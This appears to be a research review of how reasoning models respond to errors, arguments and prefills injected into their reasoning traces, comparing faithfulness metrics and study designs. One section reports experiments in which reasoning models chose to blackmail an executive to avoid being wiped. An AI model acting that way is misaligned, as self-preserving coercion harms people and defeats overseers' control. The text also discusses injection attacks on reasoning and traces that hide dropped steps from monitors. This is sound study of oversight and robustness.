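In *Measuring the Faithfulness of Thinking Drafts in Large Reasoning Models*, Xiong, Qi and colleagues (2025) gave models credit for openly correcting an error inserted into a reasoning trace. They tested six open-weight reasoning models on the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond and 88 factual questions from MMLU. The main results use traces written by DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B. The inserted step restated the answer options incorrectly, either by moving the labels, so that the text of option A appeared under B, or by introducing a mistake into the option that the trace had chosen.

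A model can deal with such a step faithfully in two ways:

faithful = (corrects the step openly and keeps its conclusion) or (does not correct it and changes its conclusion accordingly)

For example, if the labels move and a trace that had concluded A does not mention the change, it should now conclude B. Keeping A without comment counts as unfaithful.

Each inserted step was written either as ordinary forward reasoning or as backtracking, in which the model seems to stop and revise. Backtracking steps had higher faithfulness rates in 21 of the 24 comparisons. Xiong and colleagues suggest that models sometimes overlook a forward step and continue their earlier line of reasoning, while a backtracking step prompts them to pay attention again.

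A second group of tests examined whether the response follows the trace. The researchers added a new conclusion to the trace, ended the thinking and had the model answer, either immediately or after writing an explanation. In one version the conclusion was a bare assertion, and in the other it came with a plausible argument. The table gives percentages for GPQA, averaged over the versions of each test.

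| Model | Faithful to a forward step | Faithful to a backtracking step | Adopts new conclusion, after explaining | Adopts new conclusion, at once | Same answer both ways |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill 7B | 41.2 | 49.8 | 21.4 | 57.9 | 48.7 |
| R1-Distill 8B | 40.2 | 52.0 | 34.3 | 52.7 | 68.2 |
| R1-Distill 14B | 47.6 | 62.4 | 39.3 | 53.5 | 71.2 |
| R1-Distill 32B | 50.9 | 64.6 | 30.1 | 51.5 | 67.1 |
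| QwQ-32B | 47.3 | 68.9 | 19.4 | 19.7 | 83.8 |
| Skywork-OR1 32B | 48.9 | 62.9 | 21.3 | 38.6 | 66.8 |

Explaining first made most models much less likely to adopt the new conclusion, so they were still reasoning in the response. Xiong and colleagues call the last column "draft reliance" and treat getting the same answer both ways as evidence that the trace alone determined it. That doesn't follow, because QwQ-32B gave the same answer both ways more often than any other model but adopted the new conclusion least often. It was probably keeping the original answer, which the question and the earlier part of the trace still supported.

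Further reinforcement learning turned the 32-billion-parameter R1-Distill model into Skywork-OR1 and lowered its average rate of adopting the new conclusion by 11 percentage points on GPQA and 32 on MMLU. Xiong and colleagues see this as a loss, because an overseer who edits the trace would have less control over the answer. They acknowledge that departing from the trace can improve accuracy but say they care more about consistent behaviour. However, a robust model should also ignore the edit when it is an unsupported sentence at the end of a sound argument.

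### RFEval's two conditions

Han and colleagues combined two conditions in RFEval, their benchmark of 7,186 questions paired with persuasive arguments for wrong answers. They ran 12 open-weight reasoning models with and without the argument at the start of the trace. In the clean run o, the model produces reasoning r and answer a. In the run with injection o′, the model is given the argument r′ and then produces reasoning r_new and answer a′. S is the stance of a piece of text, meaning the answer it supports.

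The first condition, χ, is consistency. Each part of the output must have the same stance as the part before it or identify the flaw that justifies a change:

χ(o) = 1 if every change of stance in o is explained, otherwise 0

The second condition, κ, is causal influence. Injecting the argument must change the stance of the reasoning or the answer:

κ(o, o′) = 1 if S(r_new) ≠ S(r) or S(a′) ≠ S(a), otherwise 0

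A question counts as faithful only if both runs are consistent and the argument had an influence:

RF = χ(o) · χ(o′) · κ(o, o′)

Han and colleagues score only questions for which S(r′) ≠ S(r). If the injected argument and the model's own reasoning supported the same answer, an unchanged result would not show whether the argument had influenced the model. About 73% of the questions passed this filter.

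On this measure, 49.7% of the outputs were unfaithful. Faithfulness ranged from 26.1% for Magistral-Small to 73.3% for Qwen3-32B, and from 24.2% on code to 70.2% on legal questions. The models rarely contradicted themselves without interference, and Qwen3-32B was consistent in 99% of its clean runs. Checking consistency at every step, instead of treating the reasoning as one block, lowered Qwen3-32B's score to 47.2%.

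Under the influence condition, an output can count as unfaithful even when the model openly corrects the injected argument. Suppose a model answers 7.2% in the clean run, then reads an injected argument for 6%, explains what is wrong with it and answers 7.2% again. Neither its reasoning nor its answer has changed stance, so κ is 0 and the output counts as unfaithful. Han and colleagues give an open correction as an example of faithful output, but under their formula that label is right only if the model took a different stance in the clean run.

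Conversely, if an output is consistent but fails the influence condition, its new reasoning has the same stance as the clean run and therefore contradicts the injected argument. To be consistent, the model must have identified the flaw in that argument, so the output is an open correction.

The next table compares how the three tests classify the four outcomes when the model's clean run was correct and consistent.

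| Outcome | Recovered | Lanham and colleagues | Xiong and colleagues | Han and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrects openly | yes | unfaithful | faithful | unfaithful |
| Corrects silently | yes | unfaithful | unfaithful | unfaithful |
| Follows the error through | no | faithful | faithful | faithful |
| Follows the error but answers otherwise | yes | unfaithful | faithful within the trace, unfaithful in the answer | unfaithful |

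When a model is right to begin with, the first and third of these tests count it as faithful only if it is misled. Some of the 49.7% must therefore reflect good behaviour if it includes open corrections, though the published figures don't show how much. Open corrections are likely to be found among the failures that Han and colleagues attribute to missing influence, which make up 75% of Magistral-Small's failures and just over half of all failures in mathematics and code. In the gpt-oss models, by contrast, most failures were inconsistencies, and over 85% of the breaks in stance came where the model took over from the injected argument, which is consistent with silent rejection.

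The results on training are ambiguous in the same way. Adding reinforcement learning after supervised training lowered the RFEval faithfulness score from 60.1% to 46.3% for MiMo-7B and from 61.4% to 50.9% for Olmo-3-7B. Li and Goyal found that reinforcement learning made models recover more often from distractions. Both findings may result from a weaker tendency to follow injected text, which raises recovery and lowers the faithfulness score.

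Han and colleagues found almost no correlation between faithfulness and accuracy (0.09, 95% interval −0.14 to 0.31) after adjusting for differences between models and tasks. *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) also reports only a weak link, in reasoning that its researchers labelled for faithfulness. Of 790 correct answers, 185 came with unfaithful reasoning. A high benchmark score is thus poor evidence that a model's traces explain its answers.

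### Misleading openings about images

In models that reason about pictures, the right answer and the injected error are easier to trace to separate sources, because the answer comes from the image and the error from the text. Zhao, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs*, tested five versions of Qwen2.5-VL-7B that had been further trained with reinforcement learning. In the "Wrong-Think" condition, the reasoning trace began with a false statement about the picture, for example about which side of an object faced the camera, and the model continued the trace.

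Accuracy fell substantially, but adding "But I think" after the false statement recovered much of the loss. The models mostly didn't need a reasoning trace for these questions. When Zhao and colleagues replaced the trace with a short uninformative block, accuracy changed by less than 2.5 points in 23 of 25 comparisons, and the two larger changes were improvements. So a wrong trace can lower accuracy even on questions where a sound trace adds little.

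Zhao and colleagues used a language model to compare the conclusion of each trace with the final answer. After a misleading opening, many correct answers followed traces that had concluded something else. The models that kept the most accuracy also had the most disagreement between trace and answer, even in clean runs. For one of them, SpaceR, the probability it gave the right option in the clean run predicted very well whether its answer would survive the misleading opening, with an AUROC of 0.945. The researchers compare such models to "stubborn experts", which answer from the picture whatever the trace concludes.

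However, a model can be more robust without being less consistent. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and 3.1 Pro lost less accuracy than the open models, and their answers agreed with their traces more often. The comparison is rough because the researchers could only prompt these models to begin with the false statement. In the researchers' training runs, reinforcement learning raised accuracy, but agreement between trace and answer declined. Rewarding agreement restored it, but combining that reward with misleading training examples made training unstable and did little to improve robustness.

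Zhao and colleagues make clear that agreement is also narrower than faithfulness in the usual sense. If a model follows a false statement to a wrong answer, its trace and answer agree perfectly. They would also agree if the model reached its answer first and wrote a matching trace afterwards.

### Working the problem out again

A model that silently corrects an injected step may have solved the problem again. In the television example, "So 24% of 30% is 7.2%" is a complete calculation and could accurately describe how the model got its answer. The researcher wrote the only sentence that went unused. Counting a silent correction as unfaithful assumes that a model must either use the injected step or reject it in writing.

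Jia and Mu argue that their test largely avoids this problem because the model continues directly from the altered step, instead of answering in a new turn where it could start over. This argument is weak because the question and the correct earlier steps are still in the input, and the model can return to them at any point.

Xiong and colleagues have a better reply, based on the purpose of faithfulness. Someone who monitors a trace, or edits it to steer a model, needs to know which steps matter. If the model can drop a step without indicating it, the trace is less useful for both purposes, even if it reports the new calculation accurately. This supports recording silent corrections as a problem for oversight, but it doesn't establish that the model reached its answer through hidden reasoning.

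The immediate-answer test helps to separate these possibilities because it leaves no room for new written reasoning. When the new conclusion was a bare assertion, the 7-billion-parameter R1-Distill model adopted it 77% of the time if it had to answer at once, but only 23% of the time if it could explain first. Most of its departures from the trace therefore depended on reasoning visible in the response. QwQ-32B adopted the assertion only 12% of the time when it had to answer at once and 17% when it could explain first, so new written reasoning can't account for its resistance.

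Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that an explanation can be incomplete without being unfaithful. They studied hints placed in the prompt, such as a professor's supposed opinion, that changed a model's answer without appearing in its reasoning. Gemma 3 4B often left the professor's hint out of a single sample, but the probability that at least one of 16 samples mentioned it was nearly 90%. Extra samples barely raised the probability of a mention when the hint was hidden in metadata or visual markers. The same method could be used on injected errors. If a model mentions the error in only some continuations, the others may just be less complete. However, "at least one of 16" is a lenient standard, and the share of samples that mention the error would be more informative.

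*Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026) cites work by Gur-Arieh and colleagues that tested measures of faithfulness based only on whether a model's answer changes. These measures did worse than chance on reasoning whose faithfulness was known by construction.

How strongly a silent correction suggests unfaithfulness should therefore depend on what the model writes next. If the model writes out a new calculation that leads to its answer, its failure to mention the error is weak evidence of unfaithfulness. If it goes straight from "20% of those people" to "7.2%", the evidence is much stronger, because the text can't explain the answer. A researcher could check the first case by corrupting the new calculation as well. If the answer then changed, the model was relying on that calculation.

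### What a recovery study should record

Accuracy alone can't separate any of these outcomes except following the error through. A recovery study that also wants to be informative about faithfulness should record the following for each run:

- **The final answer itself**, and not only whether it is right. A wrong answer may be the one the injected text supports, which suggests that the model followed it, or a different one, which may be an ordinary mistake.
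- **The conclusion of the trace**, separately from the final answer, to identify models that follow an error in their thinking and then answer otherwise.
- **Whether the model names the error**, and whether it does so in the trace or only in the response.
- **Whether the text after the injection contains the work that leads to the answer.** This separates a silent but complete new solution from an unexplained jump.
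- **The same facts for the clean run**, since some models contradict their traces without any injection.

Whoever runs the study should also publish the judge's instructions and check a sample of the labels by hand, because such instructions greatly affected Jia and Mu's results.

These records would distinguish between two hypothetical models that each recover on 80 of 100 questions. The first corrects the error openly 70 times and silently 10 times. The second corrects it openly 10 times and silently 30 times, and the other 40 times it gives the right answer in its response after reaching the wrong conclusion in its trace. A user who only needs answers could choose either model, but an overseer who has to find mistakes by reading traces should prefer the first.

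## Whether the model treats the injected text as its own

An injection test measures self-correction only if the model treats the injected text as it would treat a mistake of its own. Nearly all the results so far depend on this assumption, which could be wrong. The test would overstate the model's robustness if the model rejected an injected passage because it read oddly, but would have accepted an equally wrong passage of its own. It would understate robustness if the injected passage disrupted the model in a way that its own mistakes don't.

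Nothing in the string marks who wrote each token, so injected text can differ from the model's own only in its wording, its content and how well it fits the text before it.

### On-policy and off-policy text

A language model's policy is the set of probabilities it gives to possible next tokens. Text is on-policy if it was sampled from the tested model in the context where it appears. Text from another source, or from the same model in a different context, is off-policy. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) uses a slightly looser definition, counting text as on-policy if the model could plausibly have produced it from the text before it.

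Most injected text is off-policy by either definition, including the distractions that Li and Goyal used. Each model had written its own distractions, but a model almost never starts on a different question halfway through a problem. Some of the training studies used text from a model's own failed attempts at the same question, which is on-policy.

### How to obtain a bad thought by resampling

Macar and colleagues recommend resampling as an alternative to writing the text by hand. Applied to a recovery test, it would work like this:

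1. Let the model answer the question, and choose a position in its trace.
2. Delete everything after that position and have the model write the next step again, many times.
3. Keep the versions with the wanted property, such as a false sum.
4. Let the model continue several times from each version kept, and score the answers.

The discarded versions provide a control, since many of them are correct steps by the same author at the same position.

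Let π be the probability that the next step has the wanted property, W. With q for the question and o for the trace so far, a step s that has the property appears among the selected steps with probability

p(s | q, o, W) = p(s | q, o) / π

Finding one such step takes 1/π samples on average. If a model gets 3 + 4 wrong once in 10,000 attempts, a researcher needs about 10,000 samples to get one wrong answer. No feasible number of samples would produce a paragraph about photosynthesis in the middle of an algebra problem. Resampling therefore can't replace the irrelevant text that Yang and colleagues inject, but it suits errors that a model makes fairly often.

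The size of π also affects how to interpret a recovery. A model that makes an error once in 10,000 attempts will almost certainly correct it by rechecking the sum, but a model that makes the error in half of all attempts will often repeat it when it checks. A study that resamples errors should therefore report recovery separately for rare and common ones.

### Deterring a model from blackmail

Macar and colleagues compared on-policy and off-policy text in a scenario about an AI assistant that reads a company's email. The assistant learns that the company will wipe it and that the executive in charge is having an affair. The researchers collected traces in which reasoning models decided to blackmail the executive, and inserted sentences that might deter them, such as expressions of doubt or ethical concerns. They did the same in a scenario about whistleblowing.

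The off-policy sentences were handwritten or taken from either another model's traces or other traces by the same model. For the on-policy sentences, the researchers resampled at the chosen position and kept the candidates closest to the intended meaning. Off-policy sentences mostly had very little effect on the rate of blackmail or whistleblowing. On-policy sentences had larger and more consistent effects, and in some cases eliminated the behaviour.

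The table shows the immediate effect of the inserted sentences, as percentages, and also covers a smaller test on mathematics problems. In the remaining cases, the model referred to the inserted sentence but kept to its plan.

| Source of the sentence | Blackmail: ignored | Blackmail: plan changed | Whistleblowing: ignored | Whistleblowing: plan changed | Mathematics: ignored | Mathematics: plan changed |
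|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written by hand | 24.5 | 64.7 | 14.0 | 78.5 | 9.2 | 64.7 |
| Another model | 26.1 | 64.2 | 25.7 | 70.5 | 24.2 | 49.9 |
| Same model, another trace | 27.6 | 62.0 | 17.8 | 77.8 | 22.5 | 48.6 |
| Resampled | 11.4 | 67.4 | 7.1 | 87.4 | 32.3 | 55.1 |

In the blackmail scenario, models ignored sentences taken from their own other traces about as often as sentences from other models. How often they ignored a sentence depended on whether it fit the place where it was inserted, not on who wrote it. In the printed examples, one handwritten insertion, "Actually, I'm not sure about this", followed a sentence that reported the contents of an email, so there was little to be unsure about. A resampled insertion, "However, that's speculative", followed a guess, so it made sense there.

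In mathematics, the pattern partly reversed. Models ignored handwritten sentences least often and resampled ones most often, although the resampled ones had a slightly larger average effect on a scale from 0 to 5 (3.84, compared with 3.49 to 3.59 for the others). Macar and colleagues suggest that a correction in mathematics depends less on its context. Most injection tests use mathematics, so the blackmail results are a weak reason to dismiss them and a better reason to doubt tests in which a researcher edits a model's reasoning about what to do.

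Macar and colleagues also measured how persistently an idea returns after it is removed. They resampled a sentence, looked for the same idea later in the reasoning, resampled again where it reappeared, and counted the rounds until it stopped reappearing. Statements about self-preservation disappeared after about one to four rounds and had almost no influence on the decision to blackmail. Planning statements were harder to remove and had more influence. A similar tendency for ideas to return could inflate recovery rates. If a researcher replaces a correct step with a wrong one, the earlier reasoning may lead the model to write the correct step again, even without detecting the error.

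### Misleading text in the model's own style

Another experiment by Macar and colleagues comes close to an injection test with plausible text. They gave the 14-billion-parameter R1-Distill model multiple-choice questions with a hint that a professor favoured one of the wrong answers. For each of 40 questions where the hint had an effect, they chose a trace that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then removed the hint from the question, kept the first part of the trace, and let the model continue 100 times from each sentence.

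The more of the trace the researchers kept, the more often the model gave the hinted answer. The increase was usually gradual, and no single sentence caused it. Although the model no longer had any reason to favour that answer, it did not immediately abandon it. Each sentence was only slightly slanted, and the model had written all of them in almost the same context.

This is a serious problem for the more reassuring results on recovery. Von Recum and colleagues inserted one wrong step in a sound trace, and most models recovered nearly every time. The biased traces contained no such obvious break, so a model that reliably rejects a sudden false statement may still follow an argument that goes wrong gradually.

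### Whether a model can tell when asked

Wang and colleagues (June 2026) tested whether models can distinguish altered output from their own, an ability they call prefill awareness. They used harmless preferences, such as indie games or blockbuster games, because a model might reject harmful text without suspecting that anyone had inserted it. From 1,527 questions they kept, for each model, those on which it gave the same preference in all seven rewordings. They then altered the model's output in one of three ways:

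- **Thinking.** They supplied the start of a reasoning passage and cut it off mid-sentence.
- **Direct answer.** They supplied roughly the first 25 words of the reply.
- **Earlier turn.** They invented a complete earlier reply, after which the user asked for a final answer.

Detection means the model, when asked afterwards, answered that some of the output was not its own. Resistance means its final choice differed from the one the inserted text favoured. Resistance is like recovery, except that these questions have no correct answer.

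Claude Opus 4.5, a model from Anthropic, had a balanced accuracy of 67.6% on altered thinking that argued against its preference. It raised no false alarms on unaltered output, so its detection rate d follows from

67.6 = (d + 100) / 2

which gives d ≈ 35%. It resisted in 48.6% of cases. The next table combines these figures with the published overlap between detection and resistance.

| | Resisted | Went along with the text |
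|---|---|---|
| Detected the alteration | about 24% | 11% |
| Did not detect it | 25% | about 40% |

In half of the cases of resistance, therefore, the model did not detect the injected text. The other cases don't show that detection caused the resistance, because the researchers asked about authorship only after the model had answered. A model that had reversed its position could take the contradiction as a sign of tampering. Opus reasoned this way in one printed explanation, where its thinking block leaned towards saltwater but its answer chose freshwater.

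Detection and resistance depended on different features of the inserted text. When another model reworded the text, Opus's odds of detecting it rose almost fivefold, but resistance hardly changed. When the text contained an argument against Opus's preference instead of for it, the odds of resistance rose about 32-fold and the odds of detection less than twofold. If this carries over to errors, a model's recovery depends mainly on whether it disagrees with the content, which is what an injection test is supposed to measure.

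Results from a set of moral questions and statements about power-seeking support the same conclusion. Opus resisted altered thinking in 86.8% of these cases, but its balanced accuracy fell to 52.7%, close to chance. When it objected, it attributed the problem to the question or treated the inserted text as its own mistake, for instance by writing that it had been overthinking. It almost never denied that the text was its own.

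Wang and colleagues also found that detection of altered thinking fell from 34% to 6% when they wrote the inserted text to imitate five samples of Opus's own output. In a separate comparison, letting Opus reason before giving its verdict raised balanced accuracy from 72% to 96%. A warning about inserted text before the task raised resistance by 17 to 45 percentage points, depending on how they had altered the output, so mentioning possible tampering in the prompt changes the test.

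The open models in the study (Gemma 3 27B, Qwen3-coder and DeepSeek V3) almost never detected ordinary alterations. DeepSeek V3 did not flag any of the text even after the researchers rewrote it in pirate dialect. This is mildly reassuring about the older injection tests, which mostly used open models, though none of these three is a reasoning model like those the tests examined.

### Clues that have nothing to do with authorship

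A model can also appear to recognise foreign text when it is reacting to an artefact of the test setup. Wang and colleagues found that Inspect, a software framework for evaluations, had added hidden tags to messages from GPT-5.2 when it reloaded them. Opus cited the tags as evidence that the messages were not its own, and removing them substantially changed how often models disowned the text. A stray line break or misplaced marker can cause a similar problem in an injection test.

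Some models were more likely to claim programming work as their own if it had succeeded. In an injection test, a model might therefore disown a wrong solution just because it is wrong. Asking a model whether it wrote the injected text is informative only if the researcher also asks about correct text the model didn't write and about errors it made itself.

A model's explanations are also an unreliable guide to the clues it used. When Opus explained how it had detected altered thinking, in 97% of cases it cited the structure of the reply, mainly the visible thinking block. But the unaltered replies printed for comparison also contain thinking blocks, and Opus raised no false alarms in the main test. Something else in the text must have helped it tell them apart, and the effect of imitating Opus's style suggests that it was the style.

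### Recognition without being asked

Models react to their own text even when nobody asks about it. Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, measured this with the entropy of the next-token probabilities:

H = −Σ p(v) log p(v)

The sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. Entropy is low when the model is nearly certain of the next token and high when many tokens are plausible. Five chat models each read their own and each other's answers to the same 20 prompts. Every model had its lowest entropy on its own answers. The effect was absent in models with about 2 billion parameters and grew with size. It was also absent in a 70-billion-parameter base model, which lacks the later training that turns a model into an assistant.

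A model's plans, as well as the text's style, affect whether it treats injected text as its own. A chat model asked to think of a food has usually chosen one before it starts writing. Forcing the reply to begin "Haggis is" kept entropy higher through the rest of the answer than when the same opening followed a request to describe haggis. The same happened with all eight topics tested.

Higher entropy after an injection could help or harm recovery, because it makes both an unusual continuation such as "Wait, that's wrong" and a new mistake more likely. Asvin G. and Lindsey did not test reasoning traces or measure recovery, so their results establish a difference in the model's state but not whether that difference would raise or lower a robustness score.

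They also found that a model's ability to report a prefill works separately from this automatic reaction. The model compares the answer with what it had intended to write, which is stored in its internal representation of the user's message. When the researchers replaced this representation with one from a request to describe haggis, the model stopped reporting that "Haggis is" was a prefill. This worked even when they made the replacement after the answer was complete, just before the model judged whether it was a prefill. The model apparently makes the comparison only when it has to give that judgement, so it may be able to recognise an injection but never do so while reasoning.

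### What a probe can separate

von Recum and colleagues looked for a difference inside reasoning models. For each of their interventions, they took 600 altered and 600 untouched traces, recorded the hidden state at the last token, and trained a simple classifier on 80% of them. On the rest, the classifier separated paraphrased reasoning from native reasoning with an accuracy of up to 0.996, clearly better than for most of the other interventions.

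Von Recum and colleagues take this as a hint that models prefer their own style of reasoning. The probe supports only the weaker conclusion that the hidden states differ, and a model can represent a difference in style without using it to decide what to trust. The classifier also had more to detect after paraphrasing, which changed the whole trace up to that point, while the other interventions changed only one step. The classifier's accuracy rose sharply right after the first attention layer, as one would expect if it relied on wording. The lower accuracy of answers after paraphrasing is better evidence that style affects reasoning.

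Recovery rates suggest that authorship matters little in mathematics and logic. When the 8-billion-parameter R1-Distill model took over a trace after an intervention, it recovered in 94.0% of cases if it had written the trace itself, 93.8% if QwQ-32B had written it, and 90.8% if the smallest R1-Distill model had. Li and Goyal found that distractions from other models did about as much damage as a model's own.

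The models' wording after an intervention is also consistent with the premise that they treat the injected text as their own. Von Recum and colleagues grouped 100,000 expressions of doubt by meaning, and the largest groups include sentences such as "Alright, now I need to get back on track." The model writes as though it had lost track by itself. But a model trained to write in the first person might use such phrases whatever it represents internally.

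### The trouble with closed models

Anthropic's current rules for Claude keep outside researchers from running the test in its proper form.

According to Anthropic's developer documentation, the text in a visible thinking block is a summary, never the raw reasoning, and many models return no text there by default. The full reasoning is encrypted in a signature. According to AWS's *Thinking encryption*, the service uses this signature to verify that Claude generated the reasoning. A researcher therefore can't read the original reasoning to choose where to insert text, or write a passage that would pass verification.

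A signature alone would still let a researcher move a genuine thinking block from one conversation to another. This would be an irrelevant injection in the model's own words. Anthropic has added a check that returns an error if anyone has changed the messages, tools or instructions before a thinking block. According to Anthropic's *Release notes*, the check applies to every account for Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2. Together, the signature and the check come close to requiring that all reasoning be on-policy, meaning that the model wrote it in the context where it appears.

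Prefilling the visible answer has become harder too. Anthropic still documents the feature, but Claude models from the 4.6 generation onward reject any request that ends with a partial reply. Wang and colleagues tested 75 combinations of model and provider from 14 laboratories, and only 23 continued a half-finished sentence correctly in all three trials.

Researchers have used several substitutes, each with its own weakness:

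| Substitute | Weakness |
|---|---|
| A thinking block at the start of the visible answer | The model isn't using its native reasoning, and the format may look odd to it |
| An invented earlier reply by the model | The model starts a fresh turn, and need not continue the text |
| Flawed reasoning in the user's message | The model may attribute it to the user |
| An instruction to begin with a false statement | The model knows that the user asked for the statement |

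The Opus results for altered thinking come from the first of these substitutes, with native reasoning switched off. They are evidence of how Opus treats a visible passage that looks like thinking, and may not apply to its actual thinking. When Opus resisted, it returned to its preference without comment in 53.3% of cases with an invented earlier reply and 34.9% with altered thinking. A new turn makes it easy for the model to drop the text without correcting it.

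Claude's developer could inject text directly into the model's reasoning, but outsiders have to use a substitute test for closed models like Claude. If they compare those results with an open model's results under true injection, any gap could come from the models, the tests, or both. Running the substitute test on the open model as well would show how much of the gap comes from the change of test.

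### Natural mistakes

Finally, the premise depends on whether models that recover from injected text also recover from their own mistakes. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) studied reasoning without injected text. They collected 3,427 traces from each of eight reasoning models on five sets of mathematics problems, and used a language model to find every place where a trace reached a possible answer. They called the text between two successive answers a reflection, and sorted reflections by whether the answer changed.

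More than 90% of reflections repeated the previous answer, and usually less than 2% changed a wrong answer to a right one. Reflections after the first answer used 16.8% to 47.8% of the tokens, depending on the model, but raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

These figures look far worse than recovery rates above 90%, but they have a different denominator. The 2% is a share of all reflections, including those in which the answer was already right and there was nothing to correct. A fairer figure is the net share of wrong first answers that a model repairs:

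net repair = (final accuracy − first-answer accuracy) / (100 − first-answer accuracy)

If a model's first answers were right 70% of the time (an invented figure), the observed gains would amount to a net repair of 5% to 12%. That is still low, partly because models tend to be wrong on questions that are too hard for them, while injection tests mostly use questions the model has already solved. The method also misses every error that a model corrects before its first answer, such as a false sum that it fixes in the next line.

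Kang and colleagues found that models reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones. An injection test that plants errors in easy problems could therefore overstate how well a model catches its own errors, because those are more common in hard problems, where it checks less.

Training results give another reason for caution, because they leave open the possibility that training improves recovery from planted errors much more than from natural ones. Kang and colleagues trained two chat models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, on reasoning traces cut off at different points, from after the first answer to after the sixth. The traces with the most reflection produced models 4.05 points more accurate than those with the least. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 points of this, and better correction for only 0.3. Tsui, by contrast, found that training on reasoning traces made a chat model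 of similar size much better at correcting errors placed in its own turn. The experiments differ too much for a direct comparison, since Tsui compared reasoning traces with ordinary training, while Kang and colleagues varied the amount of reflection.

### Which way the bias runs

The argument that injection overstates robustness is strongest for isolated errors in otherwise sound reasoning. Such an error may not fit the surrounding text, and the model can usually check it more easily than an error that comes from its own weaknesses. In the training runs of Xu and colleagues, a model's own earlier mistakes at first did more damage than a weaker model's mistakes, as this argument predicts.

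The opposing argument is strongest for irrelevant text at the start of a trace. Models rarely start this way on their own, so they get little practice in recovering from it. In tests by Yang and colleagues, models lost up to 92% of their accuracy. In the study of failure-prefix training, the smallest R1-Distill model lost about a quarter of its accuracy when it continued from the openings of its own wrong solutions. The models and questions differ, and some of those openings may have stopped before the error. Even so, the largest losses probably exaggerate how badly models cope with their own false starts. Those losses are still relevant to security, because an attacker can choose text that the model would never write.

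A direct test would use questions that a model usually solves but sometimes gets wrong. The researcher would cut some of its failed traces just after the first error and sample new continuations. On the same questions, the researcher would take successful traces and resume them from a similar point, both unchanged and with a handmade error of the same kind added. If several models ranked the same on natural and planted errors, planted errors would be a usable substitute, even if models recovered from them more often. If the rankings differed, scores on planted errors would be a poor basis for choosing between models.
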